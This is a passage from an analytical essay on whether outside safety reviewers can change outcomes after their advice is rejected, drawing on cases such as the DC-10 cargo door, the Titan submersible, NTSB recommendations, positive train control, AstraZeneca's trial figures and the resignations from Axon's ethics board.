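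These figures don't show that the warnings caused that fall or that the closures caused the later rise. Deaths vary a great deal from year to year because one big explosion can add a hundred. Machines removed some dangers and added others, and the hours each miner worked also changed. The 1952 law was meant to prevent major disasters such as explosions and fires, but most miners who died at work were killed one or two at a time, often by falling rock. A fair test would compare disasters in mines the law covered with disasters in similar mines it exempted.

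The Bureau of Mines' review, Westfield's *Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61* (1962), credits inspection with improving safety and reducing injuries, but the bureau was judging its own work. Counts of violations can't show whether inspections worked either, because an agency that inspects more often will find more violations even if mines are becoming safer.

### The DC-10 cargo door

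The rear cargo door of the DC-10, a wide-body airliner built by McDonnell Douglas, had electrically driven latches that hooked around rollers on the door frame. A worker then pulled down a handle that slid locking pins behind the latches, closed a small vent door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins could not slide behind them, and the handle was supposed to stop moving.

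On 12 June 1972, the latches on an American Airlines DC-10 in Detroit closed only partway. A worker could not move the handle normally, so he pushed it with his knee, and the vent door closed slightly crooked. He pointed this out to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure. The warning light stayed off, so the pilots had no reason to suspect a problem.

The door came off over Windsor, Ontario, at about 11,750 feet. Air rushed out of the cargo hold, and the pressure still in the passenger cabin above broke the cabin floor. The control cables for the tail and the rear engine ran through that floor, and the collapse cut or jammed several of them. The crew landed in Detroit with only minor injuries on board.

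NTSB investigators quickly worked out how the door had defeated its own safeguards. Tests at the manufacturer showed that a push of about 120 pounds could bend the mechanism enough to stow the handle without engaging the pins, and that the bent parts could also switch off the warning light. On 6 July, less than four weeks after the accident, the board sent the FAA two recommendations, which NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) reproduces:

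- Change the lock so that nobody could physically close the handle and the vent door unless the pins were fully engaged.
- Put vents between the cabin and the rear hold, so that a sudden loss of pressure would put less load on the floor.

The second recommendation would protect passengers even if the first failed. The board made both public the day it issued them. The board could only advise, but the FAA could issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to modify an aircraft.

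John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, replied the next day. He wrote that airlines were already checking the doors every 100 hours and would make two modifications described in the manufacturer's service bulletins within 300 hours. Service bulletins are advice, and airlines may be slow to follow them. Shaffer added that complete venting might not be feasible and that the FAA would consider the board's recommendations when deciding on further action. The board wrote back in February 1973 that even partial venting would help, but the FAA still issued no order.

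Staff at the FAA's regional office had been preparing a directive before Shaffer took over the matter. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, he and the president of the manufacturer's Douglas division agreed that the problem did not need a directive. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* calls the arrangement a "gentleman's agreement" and says that FAA inspectors had known of an earlier failure, when a cargo door blew off during certification tests in 1970.

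The manufacturer never officially explained why it opposed a directive. The encyclopedia entry *DC-10 Case* suggests a commercial reason, since a public order would have drawn attention to the fault and helped Lockheed, which made a competing aircraft. The FAA had a legal duty to promote the aviation industry as well as keep it safe.

Shaffer defended the decision, saying that a service bulletin was as effective as a directive. But Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reports that, according to House subcommittee records, several aircraft, which could legally keep flying, were still unmodified eight months after the bulletin came out.

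On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Orly airport in Paris. About ten minutes later, its rear cargo door came off, the floor collapsed and the crew lost control. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds afterwards, killing all 346 people on board.

This aircraft was still on the assembly line when McDonnell Douglas published another bulletin in July 1972, calling for a metal support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle. Three inspectors signed records saying that workers had fitted the plate, but nobody had. Someone had also set the locking pins incorrectly, which made the handle easy to close even though the latches had not caught. A worker could have checked the pins through a small window in the door, but nobody looked, and the man who closed the door could not read the instructions.

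The accident matched the NTSB's warning much more closely than the Minneapolis bridge collapse matched the warnings about that bridge. The official inquiry concluded that all these risks had been evident since Windsor and that nobody had effectively corrected them (*Conclusions TC-JAV*, 2008). Either of the board's recommendations might well have saved the aircraft. A lock that met the first would have kept the vent door open, preventing the aircraft from reaching normal pressure. The vents called for in the second might have kept the floor and the cables in place even if the cargo door had come off.

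Three days after the crash, the FAA issued its first binding order on the cargo door. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) notes that the order enforced three bulletins that predated the board's July 1972 recommendations, and that it still fell short of what the board had asked for. The manufacturer had published a design for a better lock in October 1973, and the board now urged the FAA to require it too. The State Department cable *Visit of FAA DC-10 Experts* (1974) reports that FAA officials visiting Turkey in April told the airline that, in retrospect, the FAA should have required the modifications.

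### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company, built the submersible Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Titan's hull was largely carbon fibre, a material with a short record in crewed deep-diving vessels. Such vessels usually go through classification, in which an independent society reviews the design, watches the construction and tests, and then inspects the vessel periodically.

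In March 2018, more than three dozen submersible makers, explorers and other specialists signed a letter to Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive. They warned that the company's experimental approach could have consequences ranging from minor to catastrophic, and urged him to let an independent society review and witness Titan's testing. They complained that nobody independent was inspecting the hull. They had no right to inspect it themselves and didn't claim to have found a particular flaw in it.

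Rush rejected the advice. OceanGate argued publicly in 2019 that bringing outsiders up to speed on every new idea would slow innovation, and that classification could not prevent operator errors, which the company said caused most accidents. The first point has some merit, since classification rules are based on experience with existing designs and may not fit a new material. But that is a better reason to avoid applying old rules than to refuse independent observers at the tests.

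The people behind the letter could have publicised their concerns more widely, but they had no contract to end and no authority to stop a dive. OceanGate had also dismissed its director of marine operations that January after he reported safety problems. He complained to the federal workplace-safety agency, but OceanGate carried on. Titan reached the wreck in 2021 and again in 2022, which probably made the warnings look exaggerated.

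On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded while descending, killing Rush and the four other people aboard. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced the results of a two-year inquiry and 17 recommendations. According to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*, the board named OceanGate's inadequate processes for design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the primary contributing factors. The board's chair said the deaths were preventable. WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO* reports that the board also found Rush had ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations.

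These findings support the 2018 letter's advice but do not make it a precise prediction. OceanGate had replaced Titan's original hull by 2023, so the signatories could not have known about any defect in the hull that failed. A classification society might also have missed a defect, but it could have looked for one and refused to class the vessel if the tests were poor.

### What was missing in each case

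| | Did somebody know of the danger? | Was the warning public beforehand? | Could anyone legally stop the activity? | What did that person or body do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralia | Yes, in detail | Miners, union leaders and officials knew | Yes, the state | Left the mine open |
| DC-10 | Yes, in detail | Yes, from July 1972 | Yes, the FAA | Chose voluntary changes |
| Titan | Partly; nobody independent had tested the vessel fully | The lack of classification was public; the letter was little known | Doubtful | Nobody ordered a halt |

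At Centralia and in the DC-10 case, the people who gave the warnings lacked the legal power to act on them. Medill decided whether Scanlan's department would use its power to enforce the mining law, and Shaffer decided whether to act on what the NTSB understood about the cargo door. More research would not have helped much in either case. A reviewer with the power to act might have helped, and so might a different director or administrator, since both men had the authority they needed and chose not to use it.

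Publicity did little in the DC-10 case because, in the bargaining model's terms, q was high but D was low. Shaffer turned a public recommendation into a voluntary programme without obvious consequences for himself. According to the NTSB, which tracks the replies it receives, only about half of the design changes it recommended in that period became directives, so it was fairly ordinary for an administrator to decline one.

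Titan differs from cases where a manager expects the shareholders to bear the loss, because Rush dived in his own submersible and died in it. If he was convinced that the hull would hold, threatening him with the consequences of a failure could not have worked. Someone would have needed either evidence that persuaded him or the power to stop him.

### Where a power to close could also have failed

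If Scanlan had held the powers in the 1952 law, he would have had to find an imminent danger or a violation that the company had failed to correct in order to close the mine. The dust had been in the mine for a long time, and the company could have argued that the mine was no more dangerous on the day of his visit than on hundreds of earlier days when nothing happened. Scanlan could still have ordered a clean-up and closed the mine if the company did nothing. But coal dust builds up again as soon as mining restarts, and the law guaranteed only one inspection a year.

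An inspector also answers to superiors, so if Scanlan had closed the mine on his own authority, Medill might have reopened it or sent someone more accommodating the next time. A closure power is safer when the inspector's superiors cannot easily reverse the order or remove the inspector.

In the DC-10 case, the effect of an FAA order would have depended largely on what it required. The directive of March 1974 enforced the bulletin that called for the support plate. If the FAA had issued the same directive in July 1972, McDonnell Douglas would have had a legal duty to fit the plate to the Turkish aircraft. But its records listed the plate as already fitted, so an FAA inspector would have had to open up the door to discover that it was missing. A directive that required the NTSB's full recommendation would probably have done more, because a missing part is harder to overlook when it belongs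 to a new locking mechanism.

Such an order also had limited reach. When the FAA made further changes compulsory later in March 1974, the order bound American operators, and foreign governments only received copies, according to a news report in Papers Past. An order in 1972 could have covered the Turkish aircraft while it was still in the factory, but enforcing the change on a DC-10 already flying abroad would have been up to another country.

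In 1989, a cargo door opened in flight on a United Airlines Boeing 747. Another 747 door had opened earlier, and between the two incidents the FAA had the same legal powers, including the power to compel repairs. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 747-122*, the NTSB cited as a contributing factor the lack of timely corrective action by Boeing and the FAA after the earlier incident.

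For Titan, it would have been hard to find an authority with a clear right to order it to stop diving. According to Cruising World's *Coast Guard*, Coast Guard investigators found that existing rules required too little documentation and treated deep-diving vessels inconsistently when their operators labelled them oceanographic research vessels. They recommended that the Coast Guard document such craft and review their dive plans, and that the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, extend its standards. The dive site was in international waters, about 400 nautical miles off Newfoundland, and Titan travelled there with a Canadian support ship. A US order might have led OceanGate to look for another country to operate from. The support ship's owner could have kept Titan in port by refusing to carry it until an independent classification society had tested the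 hull.

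## Does publishing a rejected recommendation change the outcome?

The NTSB published its recommendations on the DC-10 cargo door in 1972, but the FAA did not order changes until after 346 people had died in a crash. Still, recipients have carried out most of the board's recommendations over the years, even though they were not required to.

Publishing can bring in someone who has the power the reviewer lacks. If the plant's insurer reads the engineer's published report on the cracked press, it can raise the premium or cancel the policy. The manager may also find it harder to refuse once he has to explain himself to workers and journalists. The report also remains available, so years later a new manager or a legislator can look up what the engineer asked for and how the manager responded.

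In the bargaining model, publication raises q, the chance that someone able to act learns of the refusal. Suppose it raises q from 0.2 to 0.9, while D stays at $100,000 and W at $5,000. Refusing then costs the plant $95,000 on average, up from $25,000. Publication changes the manager's decision only if the repair costs something between those two amounts. He would make a $20,000 repair anyway, and he would refuse a $200,000 one even with the report on the front page. If q₀ is the chance of discovery without publication and q₁ the chance with it, publication matters when

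q₀D + W < C < q₁D + W

The width of this band is (q₁ − q₀)D. It is narrow if the people who matter already know about the refusal, or if they can't or won't do much about it.

### From recommendation to reply

The NTSB can issue a recommendation at any point in an investigation. It marks one as urgent if it thinks a similar accident could soon kill someone.

*Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA and the railroad regulator, to reply in writing within 90 days to a recommendation from the NTSB. The reply must state whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for anything it will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB must put the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. The Secretary also sends Congress an annual report on the board's airline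 recommendations, which must give the reasons for each refusal and explain any missed deadlines.

Congress made replies to the board's recommendations mandatory in January 1975, ten months after the DC-10 crash near Paris. The requirement would probably have made little difference to the cargo door, since the head of the FAA had answered the board's 1972 letter in a day. The law sets a deadline for the reply but no penalty for refusing.

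This part of the law covers only the Secretary. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks manufacturers, railroads and other recipients to answer within 90 days too, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

The board then judges the reply and gives the recommendation a status, which it can change as correspondence continues. The main statuses, from NTSB's *Status Explanation* and related pages, are below.

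| Status | When the board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the board asked |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient reports that it has done what the board asked |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient has done something else that meets the same objective |
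| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient still disagrees, and the board sees no use in arguing further |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient's reasons for refusing have persuaded the board |
| Closed, superseded | The board has replaced the recommendation with a newer one |

A published exchange can expose a weak answer. After one accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to tell its inspectors about it and to stress its guidance on airlines going through upheavals such as mergers or high staff turnover. The FAA replied that it had told all its employees about the accident in a daily broadcast and considered the matter complete. According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the broadcast went out before the board made the recommendation, and it didn't stress the guidance. The board closed the recommendation and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable.

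If a later accident involves the same problem, the board can repeat an old recommendation in its new report. In its 2025 report on the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737, the board repeated five earlier recommendations and made 19 new ones. The board has also promoted its priorities through a Most Wanted List of safety improvements.

### What the 82% acceptance rate measures

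The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations since 1967. It has closed over 13,000, and recipients have implemented 82% of those. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. The NTSB web page *Safety Recommendations*, updated in August 2026, gives 67 and 9 for the same year without explaining the difference. By either count, about nine in ten closures were acceptable.

The overall acceptance rate hardly changed between 1988 (80.5%) and 2008 (82.2%), according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). If these figures are running totals, like the 82% above, a single year of low acceptance would barely affect them.

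The rate also leaves out recommendations that are still open, including many that agencies have refused. In 2025, the board closed five recommendations to the federal road-safety agency, all as acceptable, which gave the agency a perfect rate for the year. But another 62 remained open with an unacceptable response, more than for any other agency in the department. The FAA had 60, and the department and the Coast Guard together had 197.

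The board's yearly figures count recommendations it has replaced as neither acceptable nor unacceptable. In 2019 the board closed a railroad recommendation from 2004 because it had issued a new one, which was still open, according to NTSB (2019). A recommendation can therefore go unmet for years and then be closed without counting as a refusal. Journalists who included some of these cases found a worse record. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that, over 25 years, nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the FAA ended as unacceptable or were replaced after a later crash. For the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), a journalism centre's analysis found action on just five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

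"Acceptable" means the recipient did what the board asked, or something the board considered equivalent. The label doesn't measure how long the change took, how much it improved safety or whether the recipient would have made it anyway. A revised page in a maintenance manual counts as much as a new safety system on thousands of miles of railway. A reviewer could also raise its acceptance rate by asking for less.

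Recommendations closed as "unacceptable" can also lead to real changes. In 2012 the NTSB asked the Coast Guard to bring its testing of civilian staff after accidents into line with the rules for commercial shipping. The Coast Guard introduced drug tests but not alcohol tests, and in 2025 the board closed the recommendation as unacceptable. The rate also excludes changes that organisations make during an investigation without a formal recommendation. The board recorded 356 of these in 2025. For example, after a fishing boat hit an uncharted rock near Karluk, Alaska, federal mapmakers added the rock to their chart.

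Despite its faults, the tally gives officials who want a good total a reason to comply, though mostly with the easy requests. The U.S. Department of Transportation, for example, boasted about its total in a 2012 press release, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010*.

### Fifty years to install positive train control

Positive train control stops a train automatically before it can hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter track where people are working, or run through a switch set the wrong way. In 2020, American railroads finished installing it on the lines where the law required it, half a century after the NTSB first recommended something like it.

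On 20 August 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains, each travelling at about 30 miles per hour, collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. They were on a single track, and one had orders to pull into a siding to let the other pass, but its engineer drove on. The board thought he had most likely misunderstood a hand signal from the conductor and assumed he had the right of way.

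NTSB's *Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970) recommended that, if Congress gave the FRA more authority, the agency "study the feasibility" of requiring automatic train control at points where passenger trains had to meet other trains. Progressive Railroading (2019) calls this the board's first recommendation on positive train control. A columnist in Railway Age objects that the board had asked only for a study of "a form of automatic train control". The objection is fair, since the FRA could have done everything the board asked in 1970 without protecting any trains. It would therefore be wrong to describe the next fifty years as a continuous refusal of the same advice.

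The board's requests grew more ambitious, and from 2001 train control was on the Most Wanted List in some form almost every year, according to Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*. The board also kept count of the accidents that the technology would have prevented. It told Congress that by 2019 it had investigated more than 150 of them, which had killed almost 300 people (NTSB, 2019). That is about two deaths per accident, and most accidents of that size soon drop out of the national news. The railroads objected that the system would cost far more than the accidents did.

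On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles ran past a red signal while its engineer was texting. It hit a freight train, and 25 people died. The following month, a new law required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

The crash clearly affected the timing, because Congress passed a general mandate within five weeks after 38 years without one. But both houses had already passed versions of a rail-safety bill before the crash, so some legislation might have followed anyway. Earlier collisions had not led to a general mandate, which suggests that a deadly accident was not enough by itself.

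The NTSB's main contribution was probably having a remedy ready. Legislators who wanted to act quickly could choose a specific technology, with a long list of accidents as evidence for it. Without the board's work, they might have settled for banning phones in the cab or requiring a second crew member. Measuring the board's influence properly would require comparison with a similar crash in a country where nobody had recommended train control, and even then the countries would differ in other ways.

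After the law passed, the railroads fell behind, and some warned that they would stop running trains if the deadline stood. In May 2015, an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after taking a curve at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people. The board said that positive train control would have prevented the accident. Congress had the power to make the railroads comply, but that October they persuaded it to postpone the deadline to 2018, with extensions available until the end of 2020. *50th anniversary of fatal train crash* (Paraventi, 2019), an article in the trade magazine ISHN, blamed Congress for most of the delay.

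The railroads met the final deadline of 31 December 2020. Two weeks later, the board announced that it would close three of its key recommendations on train control as acceptable (NTSB, 2021).

### After the midair collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In March, before finishing its investigation, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA about a helicopter route that left too little room between helicopters and aircraft using one of the runways. The board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately.

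The board finished its investigation in January 2026 and made 50 recommendations. Six months later, in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) complained that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps behind the collision. She credited Congress with historic steps towards adopting the board's advice, but it had left for its August recess without acting on a final bill. She urged members to settle their differences and vote in September.

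The board had plenty of publicity both times. But the urgent recommendations came about five weeks after the crash and dealt with one route that a single department could restrict. The later list was much longer and parts of it depended on Congress, so it would have been slower to carry out even if public attention had not faded.

### Three days to revise a vaccine result

AstraZeneca announced the first results of its US Covid-19 vaccine trial on 22 March 2021. It reported that the vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease, based on 141 cases among 32,449 participants. The company did not yet have permission to sell the vaccine in the United States.

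Large drug trials usually have a data and safety monitoring board, a panel of independent experts who can see the results while the trial is running. Late that Monday, the panel for this trial told the company and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a government research institute, that the announcement might have relied on outdated data. In a letter obtained by the New York Times, the panel put the vaccine's effectiveness at 69% to 74% and accused the company of misleading the public, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021).

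The institute made the complaint public in what WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) called an "unusual post-midnight statement". It urged AstraZeneca to work with the panel and release the latest figures as quickly as possible. CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reports that the company agreed the same day. By Thursday the company had published a new analysis of 190 cases, which put the effectiveness at 76%.

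The audience included the agencies whose approval AstraZeneca needed most. The institute pointed out in its statement, reprinted in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would decide whether and how Americans used the vaccine. Looking evasive before it applied would have made AstraZeneca's dealings with both agencies harder. Doctors and patients were also still making up their minds about the vaccine.

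The FDA would have examined the trial data before authorising the vaccine, so it would probably have noticed the discrepancy anyway. The institute's statement revealed it weeks or months earlier, before people had come to accept the 79% figure. The company could also comply easily, because the additional cases already existed and it only had to analyse them and publish the result.

The monitoring panel was also lucky to have outside help. It took its complaint to a government institute that could speak publicly without AstraZeneca's permission, whereas an AI evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish. Journalists then published the panel's figures, which the official statement had left out.

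The case is weaker evidence about overruling than it first appears. AstraZeneca had described the first results as interim, so it would presumably have published a fuller analysis anyway, and the pressure may only have sped this up. The revised figure was also above the panel's range and only three points below the original. The panel had good reason to object to old data, but a midnight rebuke over a small difference may have done some damage to public trust in the vaccine that the new figure did not repair.

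### When publication is likely to work

Publication worked quickly against AstraZeneca because someone in the audience could impose a large loss on the company and the fix cost little. Congress had similar power to make railroads install positive train control, but installation cost billions of dollars, and for decades Congress had no strong reason to require it. The Chatsworth crash made inaction politically dangerous, and the board's published advice then gave legislators a specific measure to require.

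The audience must also learn something new, or learn it sooner. If the regulator has refused the recommendation, repeating it to them does nothing, and the reviewer has to reach someone above the regulator. That person must hear before the decision becomes hard to reverse, and be able to tell whether the organisation has complied. An outsider can easily see whether a company has published newer figures, but it is much harder to judge whether an aviation agency's inspectors are making sure that flight operators manage their risks properly.

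The FAA has stricter rules for commercial passenger flights than for ordinary private flying, but an exception lets some air tours operate outside the stricter rules. In 2019 the NTSB recommended ending the exception and setting national standards for all tours in powered aeroplanes and helicopters. The FAA replied that its existing approach was in the best interest of safety, and that a 2024 rule already required commercial air tour operators to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. The NTSB answered that such a system was no substitute for common standards and that the rule left the exception in place. In 2025 the NTSB concluded that the FAA would do nothing more and closed the recommendation, classifying the FAA's response as unacceptable.

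The board's report to Congress, which a 2024 law requires to list refusals of this kind, gave both sides' reasons, so the disagreement was about as public as it could be. Under the conditions above, publication was still unlikely to change the outcome. The FAA had already made up its mind, so only someone with power over it could change the result, and Congress had attached no consequences to refusing. Passengers could have avoided the exempt flights, but few would know which rules applied to theirs. The FAA had also offered an alternative, and readers without aviation expertise would struggle to judge whether it was good enough.

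The advice could still matter later, as the board's work on train control did. In April 2025, a sightseeing helicopter broke up in flight and crashed at Jersey City, New Jersey, killing six people. The board was still investigating at the end of the year, so it was not yet known whether the standards it wanted would have prevented the crash. If it turns out that they would have, legislators can look up the proposal and the FAA's reasons for rejecting it in the board's database.

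## Does withdrawing from the review change the outcome?

The NTSB could not resign over the air-tour exception, because investigating accidents is its legal duty. A volunteer on an advisory board, or a consultant with other clients, can leave. People who relied on the reviewer's name may then ask questions, but the reviewer loses access to the project.

In the bargaining model, an engineer's threat to resign can influence the manager more than her resignation does. In the earlier example of the cracked press, stopping the press costs $30,000. If the manager refuses while she is threatening to leave, the plant will have to pay $5,000 to replace her and will lose another $100,000 if the insurer finds out, so he stops the press if he thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. Once she has resigned, the plant has to pay the $5,000 either way, so he stops the press only if he thinks the chance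 is above 30%. Unless he hopes to persuade her to return, her resignation changes his decision only if it makes discovery more likely.

A reviewer who withdraws publicly and gives reasons can change the outcome. Withdrawing silently may make a change less likely, because the insurer stops hearing from the engineer and may assume that her contract ran out. Still, reviewers have good reasons to leave quietly, since their contracts may forbid them to explain and future clients may avoid a consultant who denounced a previous one.

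### The Axon ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, also sells body cameras and software to most US police agencies. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The board could only advise, but Axon often listened. The company kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon also rejected some of the board's advice in those years, and the members stayed.

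In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the case for it. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could bring the Taser within range while the officer stayed back, which might save the person's life.

The board spent more than a year on that one use and designed a pilot programme around it. A supervisor would have to approve each shot before the weapon could fire. Police would need legislators' permission to use the drones, and Axon would have to be able to disable any that an agency misused.

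In May 2022 the members voted 8–4 against running the pilot, even if Axon adopted every safeguard. They worried that officers would misuse the drones or use force more readily from a distance. One study they considered found that Chicago police used force 10% more often overall after receiving Tasers and used their guns just as much, although the number of incidents fell after Axon changed its training. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, said in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* that some members also did not trust all of the country's about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, with the weapon.

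On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to be installed in schools and other public places to stop mass shootings. The board had not yet explained its vote to the company, had never considered drones in schools, and had warned Axon for years against the kind of constant camera surveillance the plan involved.

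Axon's press release, which the trade site UAS Vision reprinted, disclosed that most of the board had advised against the police version and invited the board to give further advice. It also promised a proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Friedman said he had begged Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. The board responded with its own statement, as a reviewer with a publication right might, and called the decision "deeply regrettable."

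On Sunday 5 June, board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight of his 11 colleagues were resigning. Later that day, Smith announced that Axon was pausing the project (Dastin and Dave, 2022, *Axon halts Taser drone work*). The nine published their reasons on Monday. One of the nine, Miles Brundage, later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Mecole Jordan-McBride had voted for the police pilot but resigned anyway because she believed Smith had not thought the school plan through. The resignations were therefore not simply a protest by the majority whose vote had been ignored. In their joint statement, the members said they had always understood that Axon could reject their advice, but objected that it had rushed ahead without asking for any.

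Giles Herdale, one of the three who stayed, told Dastin and Dave that he could have more influence "if I am in the tent than outside it". Axon's board disbanded shortly afterwards, so he had little chance to test this. A member who stays after a mass resignation depends on the organisation to keep the board going.

### Why Axon paused

The resignations could have caused the pause, because Smith knew about them when he announced it. In his statement, he called it "unfortunate" that some members had withdrawn before Axon could address their questions. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* presents the pause as following the resignations.

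But Axon had also faced three days of criticism from others. In a post before the resignations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, demanded that armed police drones "never see the light of day" (EFF (2022)). Civil-liberties experts warned that police could turn the drones on protesters. On Friday, Smith held a question-and-answer session on Reddit that Gizmodo called contentious. He attributed the pause to the public discussion as a whole. Carl Takei, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, credited both the "massive public outcry" and the resignations.

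The two causes are hard to separate because the board was part of the outcry. One member was a litigation director at EFF, though she served on the board in a personal capacity. Critics could also point to the board's vote and its public rebuke before anybody resigned. A better test would be a similar announcement that caused as much anger but no resignations. The timing suggests that the resignations at least affected when Axon paused, but it might have paused within a few weeks without them.

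Axon also lost little by giving way. According to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), Smith said that a Taser drone in schools was "an idea, not a product" and that the delivery date had only expressed what might be possible. Axon had no factory to close and no orders to cancel. Its shares had risen nearly 6% on the announcement and fell only 0.5% on the Monday of the resignations.

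### Axon's drones since 2022

Smith remained interested in Taser drones after the pause. At an Axon conference in January 2023, he announced partnerships with several drone companies, and Axon said it was still exploring Taser drones in schools, though they were a long way off. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September 2023, a spokesman told The Markup that the Taser drone was still in Axon's research pipeline but that the company had none for sale.

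The former members kept trying to influence the project from outside. In January 2023 they published the safeguards they had designed and their reasons for opposing the pilot. But they had signed confidentiality agreements, so they could discuss only what Axon had already made public about its products. They also lost early access to new proposals, which their resignation statement had described as one of the main benefits of serving.

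Axon had meanwhile set up a new advisory council, led by one of its own executives, and the old board's reports had disappeared from its website. A shareholder proposal to end the Taser drone cited the former members' concerns. It won 13.67% of the vote, according to PRI, an investor network that tracks such proposals. The resignations gave some shareholders an argument against the drone, but far too few voted for the proposal to bind the company.

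Axon's *2025 Responsibility Report* (2025) said the company was exploring remotely operated devices to support first responders, and that its robots would never decide by themselves to use force. The old board had also asked for human control, but Axon had proposed much the same principle before the vote, so the board can't take much credit for that commitment.

In November 2026 Axon agreed to invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio, which makes camera drones for police and the military. The deal would raise Axon's stake to about 37% and make it Skydio's exclusive distributor in the United States and Canada, according to CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* (2026). The exclusive arrangement covers public-safety agencies, according to Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*.

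This investment gives Axon a much larger stake in a company that could supply the aircraft for an armed version. It does not in itself defy the board's advice, since the vote concerned drones that carry weapons and Axon had worked with Skydio since 2021. Skydio's chief executive said in 2026 that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. He was not talking about police, but EFF fears that armed drones would spread to them. EFF also reports that another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned school pilots in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026, with drones that can crash into an attacker or fire irritants. The former Axon board members had no role in reviewing that project, but a law would have covered both companies.

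### Three resignations over an Alzheimer's drug

In November 2020 a committee of outside experts advised the FDA, the US drug regulator, on Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. One of two large trials had suggested a benefit and the other had not. The committee considered whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

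The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market because it changes a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked the committee to judge the drug on that basis, so the experts' advice did not address the grounds for approval.

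Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim resigned from the committee within days of the approval. Knopman had not voted, because he had worked on one of the trials. Kesselheim wrote to the FDA that this was probably the worst US drug approval in recent history. The resignations and his criticism did not reverse the approval. In July, the FDA narrowed the drug's label to people with mild disease, the group studied in the trials, and its acting head asked for an independent investigation of the agency's dealings with Biogen.

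The most damaging response came from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, which would have paid for most of the patients. In April 2022 it decided to cover aducanumab only for people in approved randomised trials. Few others could afford the drug, even after Biogen halved its launch price of about $56,000 a year. Medicare applies its own legal test of whether a treatment is reasonable and necessary, so it could accept the FDA's decision and still refuse to pay.

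Medicare might well have reached the same decision if the three experts had stayed on the committee. Its officials could read the committee's vote and the conflicting trial results, and the price alone gave them a reason to look closely. Several hospitals also refused to give the drug. The resignations probably did help to keep the approval in the news while Medicare was deciding.

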